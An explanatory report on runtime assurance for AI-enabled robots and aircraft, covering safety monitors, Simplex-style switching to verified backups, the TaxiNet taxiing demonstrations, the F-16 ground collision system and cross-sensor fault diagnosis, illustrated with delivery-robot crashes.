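# Runtime Assurance of What Deployed AI-Enabled Robots Perceive and Do

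## How a deployed robot can be checked while it works

Runtime assurance means checking a system while it operates and intervening when it is about to leave its safe limits. The idea predates today's robots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system that compares the aircraft's path with the terrain then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a system works the same way whether a person or software is flying, which makes it attractive to engineers who have to put limits on software that learned from data and whose behaviour nobody can predict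 in every situation.

Such software now runs cars, drones, factory arms and the wheeled robots that deliver restaurant food along city pavements. The delivery robot is the simplest of these to follow through a working day, but it can still cause harm. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that one in Estonia entered traffic and caused a collision with a bus that injured nine people.

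### The loop, and the words for checking it

A delivery robot repeats a cycle many times a second, starting with sensor readings. In *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025), researchers in Stockholm manually drove a robot along campus pavements at a delivery robot's pace. It carried a stereo camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), a satellite positioning receiver and an inertial unit that senses acceleration and rotation. Software combines readings from sensors like these to estimate where the robot is, which part of the ground is pavement, and what stands or moves nearby. A policy, the learned function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next, then selects a move, such as slowing down behind a pram, and a motor controller converts the move into wheel speeds. The robot rolls forward a few centimetres and pedestrians react to it,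 so the next sensor readings are slightly different.

A monitor is software or hardware that watches a robot's inputs, internal state or outputs and raises an alarm or triggers a response. A monitor that prevents the delivery robot from colliding must check whether the robot can still stop in time, not just whether it has hit something. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has hit nothing yet but can no longer stop in time. A robot moving at speed v with a constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. For example, at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.125 metres. If half a second passes between the sensor reading and the braking, the robot travels another 0.75 metres first, so the monitor must act on a reading taken when the obstacle is still almost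 1.9 metres away.

When a monitor raises an alarm, a fallback takes over, which can be a simpler behaviour, a stop or human help. This would usually mean braking and waiting, or calling a remote operator. Braking is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the examples of a robot that is balancing or holding a hazardous object. A delivery robot that halts in the middle of a road has a similar problem.

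Whether a fallback is acceptable therefore depends on where the robot is, so its operating domain matters. This domain, which engineers call the "operational design domain", covers the places, weather, speeds, tasks and other conditions for which the robot is approved. For the delivery robot, it might be the pavements of certain neighbourhoods, at walking speed, in rain but not on ice. The survey rejects labels as broad as "indoor operation" because they leave out variables that directly affect the risk.

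A monitor can miss a real problem (a missed detection) or report one that doesn't exist (a false alarm). Making it more sensitive usually reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, and the right balance depends on the machine. One pilot told researchers studying the F-16 system that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, so its designers kept false alarms very rare. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with a lift, where failing to detect a person between the closing doors is much worse than a false alarm, after which people can take the stairs. A delivery robot on a wide pavement is like the lift, but an unnecessary stop on a crossing is more serious.

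After an event, a robot's behaviour can be checked against two kinds of evidence. A log is the robot's own record of its inputs, internal estimates and actions, and an external record is evidence of its behaviour from another source, such as a street camera. These records matter most when accounts conflict. Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025) reported a man's complaint that a delivery robot in West Hollywood had repeatedly cut him off, and the company's reply that the robot "came to a full stop" after trying to give way. Both accounts could be true if they describe different moments. A log with reliable times could show when the wheels stopped, and a camera across the street could show where the scooter was.

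### What testing before release leaves open

The practice of establishing safety before release comes from machines that are more predictable than AI-enabled robots. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) described the safety engineering of the time as restricted to deterministic systems in well-defined settings, usually with a human operator as the last resort, as with an airliner's autopilot. Delivery robots work on pavements, which are not well-defined settings. Lichtenberg (2025), writing in Fortune about a talk by a co-founder of the delivery company Serve Robotics, listed aggressive drivers, exotic pets and the move from the West Coast to the East Coast among the things that had caused problems for its robots.

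No test plan covers every such thing, and making up for the gaps with more hours of testing is slow. If serious failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. To be 95 per cent confident that serious failures occur less than once in a million hours, a maker therefore needs about three million hours of testing without one. The test conditions must also resemble those in service, and the robot must stay the same throughout.

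Neither condition holds for long, because the robot's own actions change what it senses next. If it steers slightly too far left, the kerb comes closer and the camera captures the street from an angle that the training images may have covered thinly. The next estimate may then be worse and the next steering error larger. A test on recorded video cannot reveal this, because the recording stays the same whatever the policy outputs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes how errors spread in a similar way over longer tasks, where an early error in perception or planning may be noticed only after physical contact, or when few ways of recovering remain.

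A robot and the area it works in can also change after testing. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* reports that Serve changed how its robots operate near bus shelters and updated their perception software and hardware after one hit a shelter in Chicago in March 2026. By December the company was extending its service to three more Chicago neighbourhoods with over 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). These steps may well be sensible, but each means that the earlier tests were done on a somewhat different robot or in a different place. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) warn in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that operating outside the original assumptions can invalidate earlier verification. They also warn that in a partly unpredictable setting, testers may lack a complete account of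 the true situation to compare the robot with.

Some problems appear only when several robots work together. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the operator Coco attributed a pile-up to an error that made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station. Testing a single robot would be unlikely to reveal such a problem.

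Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose using runtime assurance to close the "residual assurance gap" that remains after design, testing and formal proof. Other recent agendas give runtime work a similar role but divide the field differently. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, divide it into design-time, runtime and evolution-time assurance, the last of which deals with change after deployment. They argue that engineers often build the safety arguments for development and operation separately, and that these separate arguments cannot keep up with updates. So far they have built only a design-time tool, which regenerates the written argument whenever a specification or its verification result changes.

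*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), a second research agenda with the same first author as the "residual gap" paper, divides the work into scenario-based testing, compositional verification (proving properties of the parts and reasoning from these to the whole) and runtime assurance. What happens in service feeds back into the tests and proofs. On this view, ensuring reliability is a process that lasts as long as the system does, and no single certificate can settle it. These agendas are research programmes, and the case for them rests more on how failures arise than on measured reductions in accidents.

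Runtime checks do not replace testing. Hobbs and colleagues expect them to add to whatever confidence engineers already have in the main controller. A period of service without recorded harm is also weak evidence of safety. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that it may reflect little use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

### Three questions and a pane of glass

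People who call a robot "verified" may have any of three questions in mind: how its makers produced the model, what the robot is perceiving and doing now, and what an investigator can establish afterwards from logs and external records. The model's training provenance, the documented or provable history of its data, code, computing and versions, answers the first question. Runtime assurance addresses the second. One question can have a good answer while another has a bad one, as the Chicago shelter shows.

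The crash happened on 22 March 2026, though Popular Science dates it to 23 March. ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026) includes surveillance footage of the robot manoeuvring on the pavement, hitting and shattering the glass, and staying there. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, explained the crash in *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, on the website of the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. He said the robots carry three internal sensors and multiple cameras, so that when one fails the others usually catch the failure, but this time all three sensors failed at once. Video from the robot's viewpoint showed that the glass was difficult to see.

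According to the summary in the AI Incident Database, the sensor systems failed to detect the wall, but they may all have been in working order. If so, a monitor that checked only whether each sensor was switched on and sending data would have found nothing wrong.

Redundant sensors give less protection when they tend to miss the same obstacles. If each of three sensors misses one obstacle in a hundred, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if all three work with light, a clean pane of glass that is hard for one to detect is probably hard for the others too, so the rate at which all three miss glass may be close to the rate for a single sensor.

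Even if Serve could produce a perfect training history for its perception software, with every image, line of code and version on file, the robot would still have hit the pane. The history might help an engineer discover that the data contained few glass shelters, but only someone who thought to look for them would learn this before the crash. A robot with a model of unknown origin might still avoid doing damage because it has a touch-sensitive bumper that cuts the motors at the first light contact.

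A log can accurately record what the software computed and still be wrong about the robot's surroundings. If the software registered no wall, a complete and unaltered log of its internal estimates would show an open path where the shelter stood. An investigator would need the raw video, or footage from a camera outside the robot, to discover the error.

External records are also incomplete. Two days after the Serve crash, a Coco robot broke the glass of another shelter. A Coco vice president said in the same article that dim light had made the glass hard to detect, and that a remote operator had then chosen to steer around a post and through the shelter. Street video of both crashes shows a robot and broken glass, but an investigator needs the company's own records to learn who was steering.

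### Noticing a violation and preventing one

Runtime verification checks the record of a robot's run against a stated rule and reports whether the rule held, whereas broader forms of checking also respond to problems. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, a language for writing such rules about quantities that vary continuously. A rule for the delivery robot might be that the distance d(t) to the nearest obstacle is at least half a metre at every moment t. The language also defines a score called robustness, which for this rule is the smallest value of d(t) − 0.5 during the run. Readings of 2.0, 1.1 and 0.4 metres give a robustness of −0.1, which means the robot broke the rule by ten centimetres.

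*COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), the report of a working group on the subject, explains that the method has limited coverage because it examines a single execution, but can give very precise information about that execution. The monitors are passive. According to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), they receive events, analyse them and flag when the rule is violated or satisfied.

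*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) defines runtime assurance as restricting a robot's actions or invoking a backup controller when continuing threatens safety. Some authors call nearly the same thing "runtime enforcement", which *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) distinguishes from verification by its corrective actions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), following an earlier survey, lists the methods of runtime enforcement as blocking, editing and replaying unsafe actions. It also argues that replacing a robot's software components needs governing as much as using them does. However, the *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* report treats "runtime enforcement" as another name for runtime verification, so a reader who meets either term in a company's safety claims has to ask whether the system can intervene in the robot's actions or only monitor them.

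Preventing a violation is harder than reporting it. A monitor can report the violation above from the 0.4-metre reading alone, but to prevent it, the system has to respond at a distance of nearly 2.4 metres, almost 1.9 metres before the half-metre line, based on a prediction that may be wrong. The prediction also depends on how well the brakes work. If wet leaves halve their effect, the braking distance alone doubles to 2.25 metres, and a response at 2.4 metres comes too late. *Who Improves the Robot?* therefore argues that monitors should track physical assumptions as well as task failures, and act while recovery is still possible. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that engineers specify, for each monitored condition, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the alarm.

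In their paper on the residual gap, Zheng and colleagues describe this arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes moves but keeps control of the motors only while the monitored conditions hold. They concede that engineers cannot monitor every property they would like to, because some depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour and others take too long to compute on a moving machine.

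The glass shelter is a hard case of this sort. The d(t) in the half-metre rule is an estimated distance, so if the robot does not detect the pane, d(t) is the distance to whatever stands behind it. The monitor may then report that the rule is satisfied until the robot hits the glass. A rule that slowed every robot within a few metres of a mapped bus shelter would avoid this problem because it needs only the robot's position, but it would not help with glass shopfronts. Serve's later change to how its robots operate near shelters may be such a rule.

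## Switching from a neural network to a safe backup: an aircraft on a taxiway

An aircraft on a taxiway is easier to protect than the delivery robot that drove into a glass shelter, because engineers can measure the aircraft's distance from the pavement's edge in several ways without a camera. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used taxiing as a test problem in its Assured Autonomy programme. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains that the programme sought evidence, during both design and operation, that vehicles with learned components were safe.

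Boeing supplied the aircraft problem. A neural network received images from a camera on the wing and estimated the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline). A conventional controller turned these estimates into steering commands.

### How the network performed alone

TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental neural-network taxiing system, often performed badly without a monitor. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran it more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline within ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It did so in 55.2 per cent of the runs and left the runway in 9.1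 per cent. When the team repeated the failed runs but gave the same steering controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates, it met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network's perception.

TaxiNet's performance fluctuated on clear afternoons because the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. The fluctuations disappeared when the team turned off shadows in the simulator. TaxiNet also veered off where a second runway crossed the first and interrupted the painted lines. Retraining on a wider range of conditions helped a good deal. The best general version met the requirement in 83 per cent of runs and left the runway in 0.6 per cent. It still failed at the crossing, and the team then generated extra training images from that stretch.

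### What the monitors did

In the demonstration, Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, let a network of this kind steer the aircraft and placed monitors around it. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how the engineers deliberately made the network defective. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. A list of the training images would have shown which times of day were missing, but not how far the aircraft would stray from the centreline at four o'clock.

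Three of the monitors estimated the cross-track error without using the network. The preferred one added up velocity readings from GPS. The second found the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It reset the GPS-based position and took over when GPS was unavailable or had the larger error. The third added up accelerations from the inertial sensors and took over only when both others had failed.

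This order makes sense given how errors build up. A constant velocity error of 0.05 metres per second puts the position off by half a metre after ten seconds. A constant acceleration error of 0.02 metres per second squared puts it off by one metre after ten seconds and four metres after twenty.

The fallback was to slow or stop the aircraft. A contingency manager predicted where the aircraft would come to a stop and issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and allowed time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' estimates to become more certain. Cofer's requirements included minimizing unnecessary stops on the runway, so the system could not halt the aircraft immediately at every doubt. The engineers used formal specifications to generate both the contingency manager and the software that chose between monitors, with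 proofs of correctness.

Cofer's slides show runs of the defective network before and after the engineers added the monitors, which intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The slides give no rates of missed detections or false alarms. DARPA says teams working with Boeing also used a small test aircraft. Their software stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, and kept it stopped until it could safely resume. When the software detected an obstacle, it found a way around it. The programme's manager said important work remained before any such technology could enter service.

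Another team in the programme did measure error rates for a different monitor on the same application. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) built a statistical model that estimated the probability that the aircraft was more than two metres from the centreline. It raised an alarm when this probability reached 30 per cent, a threshold the team chose with its industrial partners to balance the risk of leaving the runway against that of stopping too often. The model also predicted the aircraft's position over the next two seconds, in six equal steps, because the aircraft would take about two seconds to leave the runway after crossing the two-metre limit.

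The table converts the published results into missed detections of excursions beyond two metres and false alarms within that limit.

| Network's training images | Simulated test | Network alone: missed / false | Monitor: missed / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 5% / 15% | 0% / 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 13% / 17% | 0% / 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 15% / 13% | 0% / 0% |
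| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 99% / 0% | 1% / 20% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 80% / 0% | 20% / 2% |

Under an overcast midday sky, the network trained in clear weather almost never detected that the aircraft had strayed, whereas the monitor detected 99 per cent of the excursions. The monitor also raised an alarm in one in five of the cases where the aircraft had not strayed. On a clear late morning, it still missed a fifth of the excursions. It was less independent than a GPS monitor, since it used the same camera images as the network and took the network's estimates as inputs. Asaadi and colleagues describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic" about the monitor.

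### The three parts of Simplex

The Collins demonstration follows the Simplex architecture, which *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes as having three parts. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody can prove it safe; on the taxiway, this is the neural network with its steering. The safe controller, which brakes the aircraft, performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine within its limits. The decision module determines which of the two has control.

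The advanced controller starts in control. At fixed intervals, the decision module reads the machine's position, speed and direction and calculates whether the machine could break the safety rule before the safe controller has another chance to prevent it. If it could, the safe controller takes over at once; otherwise, nothing changes until the next check. A hazard that arises just after one check is not detected until the next, so the interval between checks adds to the total delay.

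Engineers then have to verify the decision module and the safe controller, but not the network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it whenever that controller changes. This saves a lot of work when engineers retrain the network often.

Aviation has a standard for this arrangement, ASTM F3269-21. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it and its predecessor, F3269-17, as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. F3269-17 covers unmanned aircraft with "complex functions", a term that Cofer applies to learned components. The taxiing demonstration followed F3269-17, according to *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), the conference paper about the project. Cofer says the aim is a standard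 good enough for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, to let makers change the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle.

### When the switch must come

Hobbs and colleagues define the constraint set as all the states in which the machine is obeying its rule now, and the safe set as the smaller group of states from which its controller can keep it obeying that rule indefinitely. Detection and takeover take time, so the decision module must act while the machine is still in the safe set, and early enough that the backup can keep the machine safe from the state it will have reached when the backup takes control.

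For an aircraft drifting towards the edge of the pavement, this means

m ≥ vτ + b

where m is the distance left between the wheels and the edge, v is the sideways speed, τ is the total delay and b is the sideways distance the aircraft covers while the backup arrests the drift.

Suppose the aircraft is rolling at 8 metres per second with its nose just under six degrees off the centreline, so that it drifts sideways at 0.8 metres per second. If 1.5 seconds pass between the sensor reading and the moment the brakes take effect, it drifts 1.2 metres. If it needs nine metres of taxiway to stop, it drifts another 0.9 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore trigger the switch while the wheels are at least 2.1 metres from the edge of the pavement. If it triggered the switch only at 1.5 metres, the alarm would be correct but too late, and the wheels would end up 0.6 metres off the pavement.

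The same calculation explains the slow command. At half the speed and the same angle, the aircraft drifts 0.6 metres during the delay and about 0.2 metres while braking, so it needs only about 0.8 metres of room.

A weakness of the example is that it assumes the drift stays at 0.8 metres per second during the delay, while the network is still steering. If the network turned the nose further off course and the drift rose steadily to 1.2 metres per second, the aircraft would drift 1.5 metres before the brakes took effect and 1.35 metres afterwards, or 2.85 metres in all. A guarantee meant to hold for any network must allow for the sharpest turn the steering permits.

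Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, or the software can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the first method needs less computing on board but can become intractable for complicated machines. The second works better in changing surroundings, but it relies on an accurate forecast, and forecasts tend to become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

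### Giving control back

Once the aircraft has stopped, v is zero and the condition is satisfied again. A system that returned control at that moment would return it to the same defective network, with the camera still in the same afternoon light. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "unlatched" if it returns control as soon as the machine is back in the safe set and "latched" if the backup keeps control until a separate release condition is met. The Collins design had a fourth monitor that checked whether the current image was representative of the training data, and the system used the result to decide when the aircraft could recover from a temporary slowdown or halt.

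SOTER, a programming framework for robots, builds the return of control into its design. The programmer defines a smaller, "safer" region inside the safe region, and the safe controller must bring the robot into it before the advanced controller can resume. The gap between the two boundaries prevents the rapid switching between controllers that could occur at a single boundary, but it doesn't establish that the original problem is gone.

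The programmer specifies the two controllers, the checking interval and the tests for danger and recovery. SOTER's compiler checks that these are compatible and then generates the decision module. In one example, a drone's ordinary motion controller runs every 10 milliseconds, its safe controller every 60 and the decision module every 150. Desai and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf controller overshot its turns at high speed and flew into areas occupied by obstacles. In simulation and on real drones, the protected software kept the drone safe, even after the researchers deliberately introduced bugs. However, the setting was simplified, with stationary obstacles whose positions the software had in advance, and no wind.

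A large robot program can contain several such modules, each with its own backup, and the backups may conflict. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) moved the framework to the widely used Robot Operating System and simulated two wheeled robots with three monitors. If the battery ran low, the robot drove to the charging station. If a plan led out of the permitted area, the robot skipped to the next destination, and if a collision was impending, one robot waited. When several alarms came at once, the robots followed an order that the programmers had set by hand, with avoiding a collision first, staying inside the area second and the battery third.

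### Twelve years of service on the F-16

The best field evidence for this kind of switching comes from the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious student pilot described at the start of this report. The system contains no machine learning. The pilot takes the place of the advanced controller, and the automatic recovery is the backup.

The system acts very late by design. During the student's dive, a recorded voice in the cockpit first warned about altitude and then commanded a pull-up, and the instructor called three times over the radio. Hobbs and colleagues report that the automatic recovery began as the instructor made the third call. Intervening earlier would have been safer for this pilot, but it would also have interrupted others who were flying low on purpose and were about to pull up themselves. In the first save, the aircraft was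 diving steeply to fire at a ground target, and the system acted "at the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Acting this late keeps interruptions rare but leaves little room for error in the aircraft's estimated height or in the terrain map.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The difference may only reflect when each page was last updated. Ground collisions account for 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The system was still in use in March 2026, when the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed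 a technician servicing its components.

Auto GCAS's saves are good evidence that a late switch to a simple manoeuvre works in service. They are weaker evidence about its error rates, because a count of saves leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary pull-ups. Auto GCAS also does not depend on a neural network's reading of a camera image, and that reading is what went wrong in TaxiNet.

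### What the design takes for granted

Simplex needs a backup that engineers can verify, but Cofer's slides note that a backup simpler than the network may not exist. For taxiing, braking is a simple backup. Avoiding another aircraft in flight is harder. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration in which a network planned a way around another aircraft while a conventional planner prepared an alternative. The runtime assurance software predicted where each plan would lead and chose between them. The tests included an intentionally defective network. In this design, the backup planner itself needs verifying, and the choice between plans also depends on predicting what the other aircraft will do.

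A trustworthy estimate of the machine's state is harder to get. Desai and colleagues assume that the estimate is accurate within known bounds. If the estimated distance to the edge can be wrong by up to half a metre, the engineers can add that to the 2.1 metres and switch at 2.6. If nobody knows how wrong the estimate can be, as with a robot that does not detect a pane of glass, the engineers cannot calculate how much to add.

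Later work on TaxiNet tried to do without that assumption. *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* describes checks on the network's internal activity that flag images it is likely to get wrong. Of 11,108 images, 82.1 per cent passed. After repeated failures, the system would abort, for instance by giving control to a pilot. The paper also derives a stricter monitor by assuming that the network's estimates could be arbitrarily wrong and working out which sequences of estimates are still compatible with safety. This monitor is safe, but it can prevent the aircraft from operating at all.

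*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also uses the taxiing problem. It replaces the network's single position estimate with a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and permits only actions that are acceptable for every position in the set. The method belongs to a family of filters that adjust or restrict commands instead of replacing the controller. The probability holds only if the images used to calibrate the set resemble those the aircraft encounters in service.

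Lastly, the machine needs a safe state that it can reach. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can stop, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft might have to circle and a spacecraft might have to enter a safe orbit. Circling uses fuel and needs clear airspace. Even on the ground, an aircraft that stops on an active runway may be in the path of one that is landing. NASA's tests of drones for flights over cities, described by Ancel (2024), used runtime assurance that was independent of the autopilot. It could carry out a contingency plan automatically or through a pilot, but a human fallback works only if the person can respond in time.

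### From taxiing to foundation models

The 2020 demonstration is now historical, but automatic taxiing is still being tested. Boeing (2025) described trials with NASA of a system that would steer an airliner from the gate to the runway with its pilots monitoring constantly. Researchers have since turned to foundation models, large general-purpose networks that can interpret a scene and propose a plan.

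In their 2026 agenda, Zheng and colleagues keep the Simplex design almost unchanged for foundation models and mostly add to what surrounds it. Testing supplies the known ways of failing and the alarm thresholds, and formal verification supplies the monitors and the limits they enforce. The foundation model helps describe the scene and make plans but does not control the machine directly.

State estimation is a much bigger problem for a household robot than for an aircraft on a taxiway, where the decision module needed little more than a distance in metres. A household rule might concern a hot pan and a child, so the monitor would have to identify the pan, locate the child and detect whether either is moving. Zheng and colleagues therefore want the perception software to pass on its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which its output is reliable, and to report "unknown" when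 those conditions fail. A decision module could then switch to the backup when it receives "unknown". That would leave the robot idle whenever its perception was uncertain, and the TaxiNet checks rejected nearly 18 per cent of images from the much simpler setting of a runway.

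## Finding faults in what a robot perceives: tests across sensors and over time

Before a robot can report "unknown", it has to detect that its perception has become unreliable. Engineers can compare its perception with the true scene in a test, but a deployed robot has no such reference. It can only compare its estimates with each other, with earlier estimates or with its training data. Contradictions can still reveal errors. If the lidar reports a cyclist ten metres ahead and the camera reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong.

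### Modules, outputs and tests

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) presents a general method for self-driving cars based on such contradictions. It describes perception software as a set of modules that each produce an output. For example, a camera-based detector is a module whose output is a list of obstacles, each with a position and a class such as "pedestrian". Each module and each output has its own possible faults. The detector may receive an image unlike its training images, and its list may then omit an obstacle, include one that does not exist, or give one the wrong position or class. "Fault" here includes cases where the hardware and code work as designed but the answer is still wrong, as may have happened at the glass bus shelter.

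A diagnostic test compares two outputs and returns a pass or a fail. The test for missed obstacles counts the obstacles each sensor reports in the area both can see, and fails if the counts differ. This test is crude because errors can cancel out. If the camera misses a cyclist but reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the counts match and the test passes. Two further tests pair the nearest obstacles from the two sensors' lists. One fails if the obstacles in any pair are at least 2.5 metres apart, and the other fails if their classes differ.

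A failed test shows that something is wrong, but not which output is at fault. To identify it, the monitor combines the results of many tests with engineers' knowledge of the software, for instance that a module has a fault if its output does. The researchers call the resulting network of possible faults, tests and known links a diagnostic graph. The graph treats each module as a black box, so it works for both neural networks and conventional software.

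Suppose a car approaches a cyclist. The lidar and the radar each report one obstacle in the same place, but the camera reports none. Either the camera has missed the cyclist, or the lidar and the radar have both reported an obstacle that does not exist. The simplest version of the method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains these results, which here is a fault in the camera alone.

Calculating the probabilities gives the same answer. If each sensor is wrong in 2 per cent of scenes, independently of the others, the chance that only the camera is wrong is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.019. The chance that the lidar and the radar are both wrong while the camera is right is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.0004. The first explanation is therefore 49 times as likely as the second, and the ratio is higher if we also require the two false reports to match.

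### What the monitor found in simulation

Antonante and his co-authors tried the method on version 7 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL driving simulator. Three modules each produced a list of obstacles, one from a lidar, one from a front camera and one from a front radar, and a fourth module merged the lists. The monitor checked for 16 possible faults, three for each of the four lists and one for each module. It ran 18 tests every 0.3 seconds, three for each pair of lists. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck, a cyclist crossing a junction and two turkeys walking into the road, at different times of day and in rain and fog. The simulator supplied the obstacles' true positions, which showed when Apollo's lists were wrong.

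The best version of the monitor was trained on 1,320 examples to estimate how likely each fault was and how reliable each test was. On 165 other examples it classified 93.3 per cent of the possible faults correctly, with 96.7 per cent for the lists and 83.0 per cent for the modules. A simple rule that marked everything involved in a failed test as faulty scored 84.9 per cent overall. Another rule, which an engineer could write down quickly, ranked the sources from radar (most trusted) to camera (least trusted) and always marked the lower-ranked of the two sources as faulty. It scored 92.4 per cent, 0.9 percentage points below the trained monitor.

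These accuracies also overstate how well all the methods find faults, because they count every absent fault correctly marked as absent. About 85 per cent of the faults the learned model reported were real, but it found only about 67 per cent of the real faults.

The simple rules did better when the task was only to detect whether anything was wrong. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was right in 89.1 per cent of cases, against 76.7 per cent for the learned model, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues conclude that a simple rule is enough to detect faults and that the learned model is better for locating them. A designer could use the simple rule to trigger a fallback and the learned model to help engineers repair the software.

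In another scenario, absent from the training data, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the monitor raised its first alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needed 1.4 seconds and about six metres to stop. An automatic fallback would have had ample time to stop the car, but the alarm did not trigger the brakes because the researchers left the response to future work. Over ten runs of the scenario in varying light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

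All of these results come from simulation. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports a smaller demonstration on a real test vehicle. The vehicle's camera model classified a poster as a truck, but its lidar model did not identify it as a vehicle. Lidar measures shape, so a picture of a truck is much less likely to mislead a lidar model than a camera model. The monitor detected the mismatch, and the team used the recorded scene to retrain the perception model.

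### When two sensors share a fault

In the deer scenario, the alarm stopped briefly while the car was still heading for the deer. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, and both the lidar and the camera failed to detect it. Their lists matched, so every test passed. The alarm returned when the deer came back into the radar's view.

A shared fault can also lead the monitor to identify the wrong sensor as faulty. If the radar had detected the deer while the lidar and the camera both missed it, the smallest explanation would have been a single fault in the radar, the only sensor that was right. The 49-to-1 odds in the cyclist example hold only if the sensors' errors are independent. If a shared weakness makes the camera and the lidar miss the same obstacle in one scene in a hundred, the odds that the radar is wrong fall to about 2 to 1. Near a glass bus shelter,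 where the camera and the lidar are both likely to fail, the radar would more likely be right.

The researchers' formula for unreliable tests handles this situation badly. To calculate the chance that a test passes, it multiplies together one probability for each fault that the test covers. Suppose a fault in either sensor alone makes the test fail nine times in ten. With both sensors at fault, the formula puts the chance of passing at 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But if both have missed the same deer, their counts are equal and the test is almost certain to pass.

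Antonante and colleagues account for shared faults when they calculate how many simultaneous faults the monitor is guaranteed to identify. For their Apollo system, that number is five if a test always fails when it should. It drops to three if a test may pass when all the faults it covers are present, as with the deer. If a test may pass when any fault is present, there is no guarantee.

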